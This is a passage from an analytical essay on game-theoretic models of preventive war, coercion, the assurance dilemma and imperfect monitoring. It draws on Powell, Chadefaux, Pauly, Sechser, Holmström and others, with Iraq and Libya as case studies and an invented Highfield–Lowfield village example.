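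The same reasoning covers two other situations. One is an advantage to striking first. Suppose side 1 wins with probability p + f if it attacks and p − f if the other side attacks. A side that decides to talk gives the other a chance to strike first, which shifts power by 2f. Powell shows that no bargain holds if 2f(1 − d) > d, which is the earlier condition with 2f in place of Δ. If d is 0.2, the first-strike advantage, 2f, has to be larger than 0.25. Fearon suspects that such extreme cases are rare. Even in July 1914, when European leaders exaggerated the advantage of attacking first, he doesn't find them arguing that someone was bound to attack however they settled their disputes.

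The other situation is a dispute over something that is itself a source of strength, such as the Golan Heights, where a concession today leads to a bigger demand tomorrow. In a later model by Fearon, the weaker party still doesn't fight over the first meter, as long as small concessions produce only small changes in power. The rising side takes one strip after another, each time leaving the other side barely willing to accept. A dominant power could lose its position this way without fighting. War can break out over a strip that contains a mountain pass or a river crossing, because losing it could shift power sharply. In Powell's version of the model, war is certain only if losing the strip shifts the odds by at least d/(1 − d).

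### Slow decline

A tower would rarely raise a village's chances by 40 points in a year. Powell, in *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, admits that a one-period shift larger than the whole surplus from peace may seem suspiciously large. He adds that power is partly a matter of choice. If a rival gets richer, a dominant power can spend more on weapons to offset some of the shift. This spending may well prevent a war, but it raises the standing cost K.

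A shift doesn't have to be sudden, though. Colin Krainin's *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power* (2017) shows that slow but persistent shifts can also cause war, because the declining side looks further ahead than the next period. The reasoning that gave Powell's condition works for any number of periods T. If p(0) is the rising side's chance of winning now and p(T) its chance after T periods, then no peaceful bargain can hold if

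(1 − d)[δ^T p(T) − p(0)] > d

With T = 1, this is the condition from before. Now suppose Lowfield builds its tower over twenty years, so that its chance of winning rises by two points a year, from 5% to 45%. No single year's rise comes close to satisfying Powell's condition. But if the villages are patient, with δ = 0.99, all the water, now and in the future, is worth 100, and Highfield can expect 76 if it attacks today. Even if Lowfield handed over all the water for twenty years, and after that kept only what it could win by force, Highfield would get about 70.6. Highfield therefore does better to attack in the first year, when the tower has barely been started.

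The result reverses if the villages are less patient. If δ is 0.95, twenty years of free water are worth a lot compared with everything after that, so a peaceful deal can be better than war for both villages. A power that plans in centuries may therefore fight over a slow decline that a government facing an election in two years would leave to its successors.

The problem is worse when there is less to divide. In Powell's later model, the amount varies from year to year, and fighting is more likely in bad years because the rising side has less to hand over. He finds the same pattern in a model of coups by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. In that model, a government of the poor wants to buy off a rich elite that could overthrow it. In a bad year, even cutting taxes to zero isn't enough, and the elite knows the government will raise them again once times improve and a coup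 is no longer a serious threat, so it stages the coup while it can.

Credit would help. In the original village example, Lowfield's best offer fell short of what Highfield could expect from war by 2.04, or about two years' water. If a bank lent Lowfield that much, Lowfield could pay Highfield off and still come out ahead. Work by Krainin and colleagues (2022) suggests that access to capital markets can solve the commitment problem this way. The bank would, however, need a way to make Lowfield repay the loan once it had its new tower.

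### Bargaining over the tower

A simpler way out for Lowfield is to stop building when the tower is half finished. Its chance of winning then rises only to 31%, and Highfield can get slightly more from a deal than from a war. Lowfield can expect up to 4.7 from a deal, compared with 0.8 if Highfield attacks.

Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, generalizes this. In his model, two states bargain over a territory for two periods, and also over the resources, such as troops and weapons, that decide who would win a war. As long as they can divide those resources freely, they never fight, however large or fast the shift in power would otherwise have been. A rising state can't commit to modest demands once it is strong, but it can give up some of that strength. Chadefaux concludes that a shift in power can't explain a war by itself, and that something must also have stopped the two sides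 from bargaining over it.

States do strike such bargains. In the eighteenth century the French minister Choiseul held the French navy to two-thirds the size of the British one, to avoid provoking an attack. After the First World War, the United States had a larger economy than Britain and had announced a navy "second to none". The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the fleets of both countries, along with those of Japan, France and Italy, and involved scrapping 15 finished ships and 11 unfinished ones. When Russian victories over Turkey in 1769 alarmed Austria, the two powers restored the balance by giving Austria a piece of Poland. This kept the peace between them, though it harmed Poland.

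Chadefaux suspects that there are many more cases like these, because a state that expects trouble may quietly decide not to arm in the first place. That is plausible but hard to check, since such decisions leave few records.

Chadefaux also explains when the solution fails. Some capabilities can't be divided finely enough. A state can't build half of its first nuclear weapon, so it may have to choose between giving up too much and giving up too little. Prosperity is even harder to handle, because money buys both comfort and tanks. China, for example, may not be willing to grow more slowly just to reassure its neighbors. When the prize is also the source of power, he finds that war can occur if the rising side cares less about the future than the declining side does, because the rising side won't make the large immediate sacrifice that its more patient rival would need.

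If Lowfield pulls down its tower to satisfy Highfield, it also becomes weaker against the village on its other side, and each extra neighbor makes the concession more dangerous. Domestic politics can also make an agreement difficult. In 1930 the Japanese prime minister Hamaguchi signed a follow-up to the Washington treaty, which many right-wing politicians and army officers regarded as treason, and an assassin shot him that year. Even a leader who survives can't guarantee that a successor will keep the agreement.

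Then somebody has to check that the tower really is half finished. The political scientists Coe and Vaynman argue that arms control is so rare mainly because monitoring has to reveal enough to prove that a state is complying, but not so much that it threatens the state's security. An inspector who can count the stones in Lowfield's tower can probably also see where its walls are thin. Agreements on AI are likely to face the same difficulty, according to the defense website War on the Rocks.

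If Lowfield can't bargain its strength away, Highfield could still avoid a war by sending a few people over every month to knock down the latest row of stones. Schram (2021) calls this sort of low-level conflict "hassling" and shows that it can solve the commitment problem by slowing the rise. But hassling requires a small but steady use of force, so a dominant power that relied on it would avoid big wars without ever getting q anywhere near zero.

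The rising side can also make the prize less worth fighting for. *Inefficient Peace or Preventive War?* (Liu and Wen, 2021) describes a rising country that keeps its trade barriers up until the danger of a preventive war has passed. If the declining country attacks before then, the barriers stay and the winner captures only a shrunken market, but if it waits, the barriers come down and it gets a smaller share of a bigger market. This works only if the barriers do a lot of damage and the rising country prefers some years of lost trade to a war.

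Liu and Wen apply the model to China, whose trade barriers fell sharply after it joined the World Trade Organization in 2001 and whose trade war with the United States began in 2018. The timing fits the model, but this is one case, much else changed in those seventeen years, and the two countries used tariffs rather than military force.

### When the dominant power can see the tower

Another reply to the commitment problem is that most large and rapid shifts in power come from military investments, which a state can choose not to make. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro make this point in *Known Unknowns* (2014), whereas Powell's condition takes the shift as given.

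Suppose Highfield can see the building site. Lowfield knows that if it starts a 40-point tower, Highfield will attack before the tower is finished, leaving Lowfield with an expected 0.8 minus the cost of the stone. If it builds nothing, it gets at least 0.8 and saves the money. So it builds nothing, and there is no war. If the tower would add only 20 points, Highfield would rather renegotiate than attack, so there is no war in that case either. Debs and Monteiro find that peace prevails when arming is perfectly visible.

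This makes preventive war, like the tow truck, a threat that works without anyone carrying it out. Of all the replies, it most strongly supports the idea that a dominant power can rule with little force. Chadefaux's solution also avoids fighting, but it requires the two sides to negotiate and keep a treaty, whereas here the dominant power only has to watch and be ready to attack.

This only works, though, if the weaker side can choose to forgo the rise. A threat can stop a village from building a tower more easily than it can stop the village from having more children or better harvests, and Krainin's slow shifts may often come from this second kind of growth. Germany's worry in 1914 was partly about Russia's general growth. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* argues that commitment problems add to the risk of war before one state develops superintelligence, and there too the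 rise might come from ordinary commercial work that no government wants to halt.

Highfield also has to see the tower in time. If Lowfield can build in secret, it has a reason to try, because once the tower is up Highfield has missed its chance. Highfield knows this, so it may attack on suspicion alone. Debs and Monteiro illustrate this problem with the 2003 American invasion of Iraq. The invading forces found no active program to build weapons of mass destruction.

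The numbers from the village example show how strong the suspicion has to be, assuming that Highfield sets the terms each year and leaves Lowfield only what it could expect to get from fighting.

| | War destroys 20% | War destroys 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Highfield attacks now | 15.2 | 18.6 |
| Highfield waits, and there is no secret tower | 19.2 | 19.0 |
| Highfield waits, and there is a secret tower | 13.1 | 11.6 |
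| Chance of a secret tower above which Highfield attacks | 66% | 5% |

When war is destructive, Highfield attacks only if it thinks a secret tower is about twice as likely as not. A 5% suspicion is enough when war does little damage, and at that threshold nineteen out of every twenty attacks would hit a village that had built nothing. Debs and Monteiro conclude more generally that the more effective preventive war is, the more likely a state is to launch one against a target that isn't arming.

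By Myerson's rule, the more often Highfield attacks villages that have no tower, the less its threat deters them from building one. Lowfield may then decide that it might as well start building.

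## The case that overwhelming power makes obedience unsafe

In Schelling's example, a gunman who threatens to shoot if someone takes one more step must also convince that person that he won't shoot if they stop. A bigger gun makes the threat more believable, but it doesn't make the assurance more believable and may well make it less so.

Pauly (2025) points out in *The Art of Coercion* that models of war usually take for granted the assurance that obedience won't be punished, because punishment uses resources and nobody should want to spend them on a target that has already given in. In the car park, a driver with a permit is safe partly because towing the car would cost the owner $200 for nothing. Suppose a robot could tow cars for $2. Drivers without permits would have every reason to believe the sign, but permit holders would no longer be protected by the $200 price. The owner might stop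 checking for mistakes, or might charge permit holders a second fee and threaten to tow anyone who refused.

*Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, 2021) makes a similar argument about states. The more likely a state is to win a war, the more willing it is to threaten one, even after its target has given in. The target therefore has more reason to expect further demands. This can happen even if the balance of power doesn't change. Lowfield could keep a promise never to build a tower and still worry about what Highfield will demand next.

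Myerson's rule also applies to demands. Suppose a power tells a target to give up something worth V, and a punishment would cost the target L. If t is the chance of punishment for refusing and a the chance after complying, the target complies if

V < (t − a)L

With V = 4 and L = 10, some invented probabilities show how more power could first help and then hurt.

| Power making the demand | Chance of punishment for refusing (t) | Chance of punishment after complying (a) | (t − a)L | Target |
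|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.3 | 0.05 | 2.5 | Resists |
| Strong | 0.8 | 0.2 | 6 | Complies |
| Overwhelming | 0.99 | 0.7 | 2.9 | Resists |

When everyone already believes a power's threats, the chance of punishment for refusing is close to 1 and can barely rise. The chance of punishment after complying can rise much further, and the argument depends on whether it does.

### Why complying may not end the punishment

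Pauly calls this trade-off the assurance dilemma. What a state does to make its threats more believable tends to make its assurances less so.

Sometimes the state making the demand is acting in bad faith. Japan kept its diplomats negotiating with the United States in 1941 after it had decided on war. A state may also want to make an example of someone. When Cambodia seized the American ship Mayaguez in 1975, Henry Kissinger argued for air strikes even after the crew's release, to warn potential hostage-takers. This is the chain store's reasoning, and it suggests that obedience may be less safe when a power is building a reputation for toughness.

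Sincere powers can also fail to keep their word. Many have several complaints against a target, and if one punishment covers them all, giving in on one brings the target no relief. Schelling noticed that his children defied him when they could see he was "mad already". In 2023 the United States agreed to unfreeze $6 billion of Iranian oil money in exchange for five detainees. Iran released them, but before it could use the money, Hamas, a Palestinian group that Iran supports, attacked Israel. Washington then got Qatar to freeze the money again.

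A power's allies can also break its promises. In 1757 a French general accepted the surrender of the British garrison at Fort William Henry and agreed to let it leave. His Native allies, who had come for plunder and felt cheated of it, attacked the retreating column. A dominant power may be especially prone to these problems, since it usually has interests nearly everywhere and many allies with grievances of their own.

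*The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, the last chapter of Pauly's book, describes a case of nearly total power. In 2017 the WannaCry virus locked the files on 230,000 computers, and the hackers demanded $300 to $600 from each victim. A week later only about 300 had paid. Some of the others presumably had backups, but many rightly doubted that paying would get their files back. The hackers made little effort to unlock anything.

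### Resisting to prevent the next demand

*Goliath's Curse* (Sechser 2010) gives a different explanation for why weak states defy strong ones. A target that gives in easily gets a reputation for giving in, which invites more demands. The challenger could still get its way by asking for less or by compensating the target for the damage to its reputation. But Sechser argues that strong challengers are more likely to underestimate that damage, so they offer too little.

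Suppose Highfield demands an orchard worth 2 to Lowfield, which also owns four fields worth 2 each. If Lowfield hands over the orchard quietly, it expects a 50% chance of losing each field later, so its expected loss is 2 for the orchard plus 4 for the fields, or 6 in total. If it fights, it loses 5 but expects Highfield to leave the fields alone. Lowfield therefore fights, even though it will probably be defeated.

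Highfield could have avoided the fight by paying slightly more than 1 for the orchard. But suppose Highfield knows it doesn't want the fields. It may then never realize that Lowfield is worried about them. When Lowfield claims it would accept a loss of 5 to save an orchard worth 2, Highfield concludes that Lowfield is bluffing.

A challenger that could barely manage one expedition would have less of this problem. Lowfield might then put the chance of losing each field at 10%. It would expect to lose 2.8 by giving in, so it would hand over the orchard even if a fight still meant a loss of 5. Sechser's *Reputations and Signaling in Coercive Bargaining* (2018) tested this idea on more than 200 coercive threats and found that challengers succeeded more often when they were less able to return with new demands. Sechser acknowledges that such data can't show what the targets were thinking.

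Cebul and colleagues think targets may have a simpler reason to resist. In Sechser's model, Lowfield fights because fighting might protect the fields. In theirs, Lowfield expects Highfield to come for the fields regardless, so it may as well keep the orchard for as long as it can. The two accounts call for different remedies. A payment of slightly more than 1 would satisfy a village worried about its reputation, but a village that expects to lose everything has no reason to expect to keep the payment.

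### Threats that cost too little

In *Cheap Threats* (2016), Dianne Pfundstein Chamberlain blames the failures of strong states on their threats rather than their assurances. Toward the end of the Cold War, the United States began to make force cheaper to use, with volunteer soldiers, contractors, drones and borrowed money. A state can make a cheap threat even when it hardly cares about a dispute, so the target learns little from the threat about how long the state would keep fighting. Chamberlain argues that the Iraqi leader Saddam Hussein and the Libyan leader Muammar Qaddafi both expected the Americans to "drop a few bombs and go home". If targets stop taking American threats seriously, the United States may have to carry out more of them.

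Chamberlain found that American threats succeeded 55% of the time during the Cold War and 25% of the time afterward. But Sechser's review, *Costly Signals, Coercion, and the Use of Force in U.S. Foreign Policy*, points out that these figures come from only 19 cases and that three of the Cold War successes are doubtful. One was a nuclear threat to China in 1953, which may never have reached the Chinese government. If those three count as failures, the Cold War rate drops to 27%.

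Sechser also asks why anyone would doubt that a state will keep using force if force costs it so little. He thinks the problem is that force is still too expensive. Although bombing may be cheap, the long ground wars needed to defeat a stubborn opponent are expensive. In 2011, Qaddafi could see the limits of American resolve because President Obama had announced that no ground troops would go to Libya.

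Sechser's objection is convincing, and it applies more strongly to stronger powers. If a power could easily conquer and even occupy its targets, few people would doubt its threats. But its targets would worry, like the permit holders in the car park with the $2 robot, that obeying wouldn't keep them safe.

### An experiment with an island dispute

Cebul and colleagues tested the trade-off between threats and assurances in March 2018 on a nationally representative sample of 1,028 Americans. Respondents played policy advisers in an imaginary crisis set in 2025. China demands that the United States recognize its sovereignty over the Diaoyu Islands, which Japan administers and calls the Senkaku Islands. The Chinese leader looks forward to peaceful relations but threatens "active measures" if the United States refuses. Experts in the scenario explain that these measures mean provocations against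 American forces in the East China Sea.

The experiment randomly varied two facts. Some respondents read that China had military superiority in the region, and others that the United States did. Some read that China had kept to a 2020 deal with Vietnam over another island chain, and others that it had since pressed Vietnam for more. Respondents then rated, on five-point scales, how likely China was to contest the American military presence if the United States refused the demand, and how likely if it gave in. They also chose a response on a four-point scale from accepting the demand to rejecting it at all costs.

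| | Effect of Chinese superiority | Effect of China having kept its deal |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in China's threat | +0.40 to +0.45 | No clear effect |
| Belief in China's assurance | −0.18 to −0.28 | +0.29 to +0.35 |
| Willingness to resist | −0.18 to −0.21 | −0.25 to −0.29 |

More power made the threat more believable and the assurance less believable, as the researchers had predicted. But the effect on the threat was roughly twice as large, and overall, respondents were less willing to resist a stronger China. The experiment supports both the trade-off and the ordinary view that power helps a state get its way.

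Cebul and colleagues think the overall effect could reverse. Their median respondent thought China was about as likely as not to carry out its threat, so more power could still make the threat much more believable. If a target is already sure that defiance will bring punishment, more power can add little to the threat but can still weaken the assurance, as in the bottom row of the earlier table. This is a reasonable guess, but the experiment can't confirm it because China was superior in only one region and many respondents doubted its threat.

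A record of restraint seems to help more than greater power does. It made China's assurance more believable without clearly weakening its threat, and it made respondents about 13% less willing to resist. Respondents had read about only one deal with one neighbor, so even a short record may make some difference. However, the researchers found no evidence that restraint reduced the damage that power did to the assurance. The leaders of a weak state facing a real threat might also reason differently from American citizens imagining one, though Cebul and colleagues expect the effects to be in the same direction.

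### Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations kept sanctions on Iraq and demanded that it give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Iraq destroyed its stocks but hid much of the evidence of its past work. In 1995 Hussein Kamil defected and described the weapons programs to inspectors. Iraq then handed over boxes of documents it had stored on a chicken farm. Pauly regards this as a real attempt to come clean, but it convinced Western governments that Iraq was a skilled liar, and the inspectors asked for more. American officials also made clear that disarming might not end the sanctions. Saddam told advisers that they could have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without them, and in 1998 Iraq stopped cooperating.

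In 2002 the United States tried again, this time by moving troops toward Iraq, but in April President George W. Bush told an interviewer he had decided Saddam had to go. Iraq let inspectors back in after a United Nations resolution in November, which Pauly admits the assurance dilemma doesn't explain. By February 2003 an Iraqi official was telling the inspectors' leaders that war would come whatever anyone did. The final American ultimatum gave Saddam 48 hours to leave the country, but Bush was saying in private that the troops would go in even if he left.

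The troop buildup made the threat believable, but it also made it harder to keep the assurance that obedience would prevent an attack. The Pentagon warned the White House that it couldn't hold so many troops at high readiness through the summer heat, which gave Bush a reason to use them in the spring.

Bush later wondered why Saddam, if he had no weapons to hide, would accept a war he was almost certain to lose. Perhaps Saddam thought he couldn't avoid war. But he may also have expected only limited bombing, as Chamberlain argues, and few rulers would agree to their own removal, however sincere the assurances. These other explanations weaken Iraq as evidence for the assurance dilemma.

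### Libya

Libya is a better test because the threats against it became more believable before the assurances did. After the September 11 attacks, Bush sent word through the Algerian president that he would destroy Libya's weapons programs if Qaddafi didn't give them up. Pauly thinks Qaddafi took this threat more seriously than earlier ones. Yet in late 2001 or early 2002, Libya paid $100 million to $200 million for a uranium enrichment plant with 10,000 centrifuges.

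Western efforts to make the assurance credible seem to have changed Qaddafi's mind in 2003. Western governments had already tied United Nations sanctions to the bombing of an airliner over Lockerbie and American sanctions to weapons, so Libya could settle one dispute at a time. British and American negotiators kept Israel and the more hawkish American officials out of the talks. In October the two governments intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya and told the Libyans privately. Libya now knew that a confession would reveal little new. Qaddafi's son later said that this discretion had reassured his father that the two governments weren't looking for a pretext to attack.

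Qaddafi hesitated after American troops captured Saddam in December, although the capture might have been expected to hurry him along. He was afraid that he would be next, until the British prime minister, Tony Blair, phoned to reassure him. Libya announced on December 19 that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programs.

Years of sanctions surely influenced Qaddafi too, as did the invasion of Iraq. Iran also scaled back its nuclear weapons work in 2003, although nobody had tried to give it any assurance. It moved some of the work underground, but the case suggests that a frightening enough threat can win partial concessions with little assurance.

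In 2006 Britain and Libya signed a joint letter promising not to use force against each other. Five years later, when Qaddafi threatened to crush an uprising, Britain and the United States helped overthrow him. Pauly compared memoirs of the White House debate and found that the 2003 bargain hardly came up, though a few younger staffers worried that countries like Iran might decide they needed nuclear weapons to protect against an American attack.

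North Korean officials took much the same lesson from Libya. In 2018 their state media said the United States had coaxed Libya to disarm and then "swallowed it up by force". But the broken promise didn't stop Iran from accepting limits on its nuclear program in 2015 in return for relief from sanctions, which the United States reimposed three years later.

### Whether restraint pays for a power without equals

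Cebul and colleagues argue that a reputation for restraint is especially valuable to the strongest states, because their strength makes others distrust them. Their example is the German chancellor Otto von Bismarck, who took no Austrian territory after defeating Austria and then tied Germany to a series of treaties. They credit this with delaying an alliance between Russia and France for decades. But Bismarck had powerful neighbors to worry about, and a state without equals may have less reason to restrain itself.

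Suppose Lowfield trusts Highfield and therefore obeys it, which saves Highfield s a year in fighting and punishment. Highfield could break its word and seize property worth G, but Lowfield would never trust it again. If Highfield values each year at δ times the year before, it does better to keep its word when

G < sδ/(1 − δ)

With δ = 0.95, the right-hand side is 19s. If s is 1, trust is worth 19, so Highfield does not seize property worth 10. If better weapons made Lowfield so easy to control that s fell to 0.1, trust would be worth only 1.9, and Highfield would seize the property. Overwhelming superiority therefore weakens a power's reason to be trustworthy, because it makes fighting easier.

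Having more targets helps protect each of them, up to a point. Suppose Highfield rules twenty villages, each of which watches how it treats the others. If Highfield robbed one, it would lose the trust of all twenty, which is worth 38 even if s is only 0.1 for each village, so it would leave any single village alone. But robbing all twenty at once would bring in 200 for the same loss of trust. A ruler's concern for its reputation can therefore keep it from robbing villages one at a time, but offers them much less protection against being robbed all at once.

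The White House debate over Libya is some evidence that strong states neglect this kind of reputation even when it could help them. *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage* also suggests that the assurance dilemma may be worse when there is only one great power, because no other can stop it from preying on weaker states. Sechser's finding that constrained challengers succeed more often is consistent with this. A dominant power might therefore win more obedience by accepting limits on what it can do, though limits it could remove whenever it wanted probably wouldn't reassure many people.

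A dominant state could also choose threats that can no longer hurt the target once it complies. Pauly's example is an American tariff law of 1890 that caused a depression in Hawaii by hurting its sugar planters. If the United States annexed the islands, the planters would qualify for the subsidy that American growers received, so their relief wouldn't depend on a promise to stop punishing them. Many planters and businessmen who had opposed annexation came to support it, even though it would end Hawaii's independence.

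## Whether violations can be seen and attributed

Even a power that sincerely wants to leave obedient targets alone may punish some of them by mistake. The car park attendant might misread a permit and have a paying driver's car towed. If the attendant never made mistakes, a believed threat could keep every driver in line without any towing. With mistakes, the owner has to keep towing to keep the threat credible, and some of the towed cars will belong to permit holders. The argument that dominance takes little effort to maintain therefore depends heavily on how well the dominant power can tell who has disobeyed.

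### What false alarms cost

Suppose a target gains 1 by violating. An alarm goes off with probability 0.5 if the target violates and 0.05 if it complies, and the power punishes the target whenever the alarm goes off. Violating raises the chance of punishment by 0.45, so by Myerson's rule a penalty L deters only if

0.45 × L ≥ 1

which means L has to be at least 2.22. The target then complies, but it still sets off the alarm one time in twenty, so it loses 0.05 × 2.22 = 0.11 per period on average. If the two probabilities were 0.999 and 0.001, a penalty of about 1.002 would be enough, and a compliant target would lose only about 0.001.

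More generally, let d be the chance that a violation sets off the alarm and f the chance of a false alarm. The smallest penalty that deters a gain of 1 is 1/(d − f), and a compliant target loses f/(d − f) on average.

| Chance of alarm after a violation (d) | Chance of a false alarm (f) | Smallest penalty that deters | Average loss of a compliant target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 1.002 | 0.001 |
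| 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 1.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 2.22 | 0.11 |

Missed violations do less harm here than false alarms. A power that misses half of all violations but never accuses the innocent can make up for this by doubling the penalty, and it still never has to punish anyone. *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström's (2016) Nobel lecture in economics, describes a similar case. A worker's output depends on effort and luck, but luck varies only within fixed limits, so output below a certain level proves that the worker slacked. The employer can then threaten a severe penalty that a diligent worker is sure to avoid.

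False alarms also set a minimum for q, the number of punishments per period. A power with 1,000 targets that all obeyed would still punish about 50 of them per period if f were 0.05, and about one if f were 0.001. If each punishment cost the power 10, the lower f would save it 490 per period, which could fund much more monitoring, perhaps including AI surveillance.

In this example, the power can work out that everyone complies, so it knows that every alarm is false. Oddly, it has to punish anyway, because its targets would start violating if it stopped. Holmström points out the same oddity in employment contracts. The best contract pays the worker as if the employer were inferring how hard the worker had tried, even though the employer already knows that the contract makes hard work worthwhile.

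### Heavier penalties and fewer inspections

A power can save on monitoring by checking less often and punishing harder. The economist Gary Becker made this tradeoff famous in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). A violator who faces a 50% chance of a penalty of 2 expects to lose as much as one who faces a 5% chance of a penalty of 20. The second approach needs about a tenth as many inspections, and a large fine costs hardly more to collect than a small one.

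The trade works less well when there are false alarms. Suppose the car park attendant's checks set off the alarm with probability 0.5 for violators and 0.05 for permit holders, and the attendant starts coming in only one day in ten, chosen at random. The probabilities fall to 0.05 and 0.005, the penalty has to rise to 22.2, and a permit holder's average loss is still 0.11. That loss equals 1/(r − 1), where r = d/f is how many times likelier an alarm is after a violation than after compliance, and fewer inspections leave r at 10. The owner saves on monitoring and tows fewer cars, but permit holders lose just as much on average, through rarer and larger penalties. And if heavier punishments cost the punisher more, as bombing does and fining mostly doesn't, the power may save nothing on enforcement.

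To make obedience safer, the power needs a higher r, which it can get by punishing only on very strong evidence. The economist James Mirrlees showed how far this can go, using the case of an employer who can't see how hard a worker tries. The canal shared by Highfield and Lowfield can illustrate his result.

Suppose thieves steal water from the canal, and Highfield orders Lowfield to patrol it. Highfield can't see the patrols, only how much water goes missing. Monthly losses average 50 barrels with patrols and 60 without, and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 barrels. Skipping the patrols saves Lowfield 1 a month. Highfield sets a limit and punishes Lowfield after any month when losses exceed it.

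| Limit (barrels) | Chance of punishment with patrols | Chance without patrols | Penalty needed | Average monthly loss if Lowfield patrols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 16% | 50% | 2.9 | 0.46 |
| 70 | 2.3% | 16% | 7.4 | 0.17 |
| 80 | 0.13% | 2.3% | 47 | 0.06 |
| 90 | 0.003% | 0.13% | 760 | 0.02 |
| 100 | 0.00003% | 0.003% | 32,000 | 0.01 |

With a limit of 60 barrels, Highfield punishes a faithful Lowfield about one month in six. With a limit of 80, it does so about once in 60 years, and with a limit of 100, about once in 290,000 years. As the limit rises, the penalty has to grow enormously, but the chance that a faithful Lowfield suffers it shrinks even faster. This happens because larger losses are much stronger evidence that Lowfield isn't patrolling. Losses above 60 barrels are about three times as likely without patrols as with them, and losses above 100 barrels about 110 times as likely.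 Mirrlees (1999) proved in *The Theory of Moral Hazard and Unobservable Behaviour* that contracts of this kind can bring the employer as close as it likes to the result it would get by watching the worker directly.

If this carried over to dominant powers, even one that saw very little could rule with almost no force. But the result needs demanding conditions, one of which is that there is no worst penalty, or in Holmström's terms, that the worker's utility is "unbounded below". Villages have only so much to lose. If the most Highfield could inflict on Lowfield were a loss of 100, it couldn't raise the limit much above 83, and an obedient Lowfield would still lose about 0.05 a month.

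Extreme outcomes must also be overwhelming evidence of disobedience. With the simple alarm, r is 10 whatever the penalty, so no penalty brings the average loss below 0.11. Accidents can also weaken the evidence. Suppose a bank of the canal bursts about once in a thousand months and more than 100 barrels escape, whether or not Lowfield patrols. With a limit of 90, Lowfield's average loss then jumps from 0.02 to 0.78, because accidents cause nearly every month above the limit. The best limit is now slightly below 80, and no limit brings the average loss under 0.1. Most large disasters in politics have more than one possible cause, so I expect this problem to be common.

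The scheme also works only if Lowfield cannot adjust its behavior partway through the month, and Holmström thinks this is where it fails in practice. A salesperson who gets a bonus for reaching a monthly target may push sales into the next month once the target is safe or out of reach. Similarly, if only 20 barrels had gone missing by the last week, Lowfield could send its patrols home. Holmström and the economist Paul Milgrom showed that a simpler scheme can avoid this problem. Highfield could charge Lowfield 0.1 for every missing barrel, so that patrolling would be worth the same every day. But Highfield would then be collecting charges every month instead of relying on a threat it never has to carry out.

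Targets can also tamper with the evidence. After American schools came under pressure to raise test scores, an investigation in Atlanta found cheating in 44 of 56 schools and concluded that 178 teachers and principals had corrected their students' answers. A village facing a penalty of 760 would similarly have good reason to pour a few barrels of muddy water back into the canal.

### Ruling through somebody else

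Cartels face a similar problem when their members can't see what the others are doing. In a model by the economists Edward Green and Robert Porter (1984), firms keep prices high by limiting their sales, but none can observe the others' sales. If the price drops, a member may have cheated, or customers may be buying less. The firms respond to any large enough drop with a price war, and after a while they go back to cooperating. No firm actually cheats, so weak demand causes every price war. The firms still have to fight these wars, because otherwise cheating would be profitable. In *The Political Economy of Indirect Control*, Padró i Miquel and Yared (2010) relate this alternation between cooperation and price wars to the way governments punish local rulers.

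The published version of their model, *The Political Economy of Indirect Control* (2012), covers any government that relies on somebody with a local advantage to keep order, as Rome did with its client kings. Suppose Highfield is the government and Lowfield the local ruler. In each period, Highfield decides whether to intervene. If it stays out, Lowfield secretly chooses whether to try to prevent disturbances, such as riots, raids or tax evasion. Both sides then see how large the disturbance is. Large ones are more likely if Lowfield hasn't tried, but they can happen even if it has.

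If Highfield intervenes, it deals with the disturbances itself and chooses how much force to use. The lowest level of force is whatever best controls the immediate trouble, such as a curfew in the streets where riots tend to start. A curfew across the whole region would hurt both sides more and do little to prevent riots, so it serves mainly as a punishment.

Both sides are better off if Highfield stays out and Lowfield makes an effort than if Highfield intervenes. Lowfield would be even better off if Highfield stayed out and let it slack, but Highfield would rather intervene than accept that. If they played only once, Lowfield would have no reason to make an effort, so Highfield would intervene with the lowest level of force. Padró i Miquel and Yared call this direct control.

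When the two sides deal with each other repeatedly, the threat of harsher intervention can persuade Lowfield to try to prevent disturbances. But Highfield has to carry out the threat sometimes, because otherwise Lowfield could slack in every period and blame the results on bad luck. So even under the best policy, Highfield sometimes sends in troops after a large disturbance that Lowfield did everything it could to prevent.

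### Why perfect commitment doesn't bring lasting quiet

In the model, Highfield's perfect commitment to a plan helps both sides at the start, because it lets Highfield put off intervening. But it also makes any intervention permanent.

The reason is much the same as for raising the limit from 60 barrels to 80. Suppose Highfield plans to intervene for a year after any fairly large disturbance. It could instead plan to intervene forever, but only after a much larger disturbance, with the new limit chosen so that Lowfield's prospects are as bad on average as before. Since the largest disturbances are the strongest evidence of slacking, the new plan gives Lowfield more reason to try. Highfield can then forgive a few more disturbances, which leaves both sides better off. The same argument applies to any temporary intervention, so under the best plan every intervention is permanent.

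Highfield also uses rewards. The basic model doesn't allow payments, so Highfield can reward Lowfield only by letting it stop trying. Small disturbances bring Lowfield closer to that reward, while large ones bring it closer to an intervention. Lowfield keeps trying only because its prospects rise and fall with its record. These movements eventually lead Highfield either to intervene permanently or to stay out permanently while Lowfield makes no effort.

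Quiet compliance can last a long time before that, but not indefinitely. If there were a 1% chance each month of reaching one of the two extremes, compliance would have less than a 1% chance of lasting 500 months. Both endings are worse for Highfield than direct control, so it would abandon the plan at that point if perfect commitment didn't prevent it from doing so.

### Harsh interventions have to be short

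More realistically, Highfield can't bind itself forever. It can always fall back on direct control, so it will use extra force only if it expects Lowfield's later cooperation to make up for what it loses by using that force. Harsh interventions therefore have to end. Lowfield then tries again until there is another large disturbance, and Highfield sends the troops back because otherwise Lowfield would stop trying in every later period. In the long run, cooperation and punishment alternate forever.

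Highfield also has to choose between harsher interventions and longer ones. The more force it uses, the sooner cooperation has to resume to make the force worthwhile. Extra force has diminishing returns, since the first house the troops demolish frightens people more than the fiftieth. Beyond some point, Lowfield therefore has less to fear from harsher interventions because they are so much shorter.

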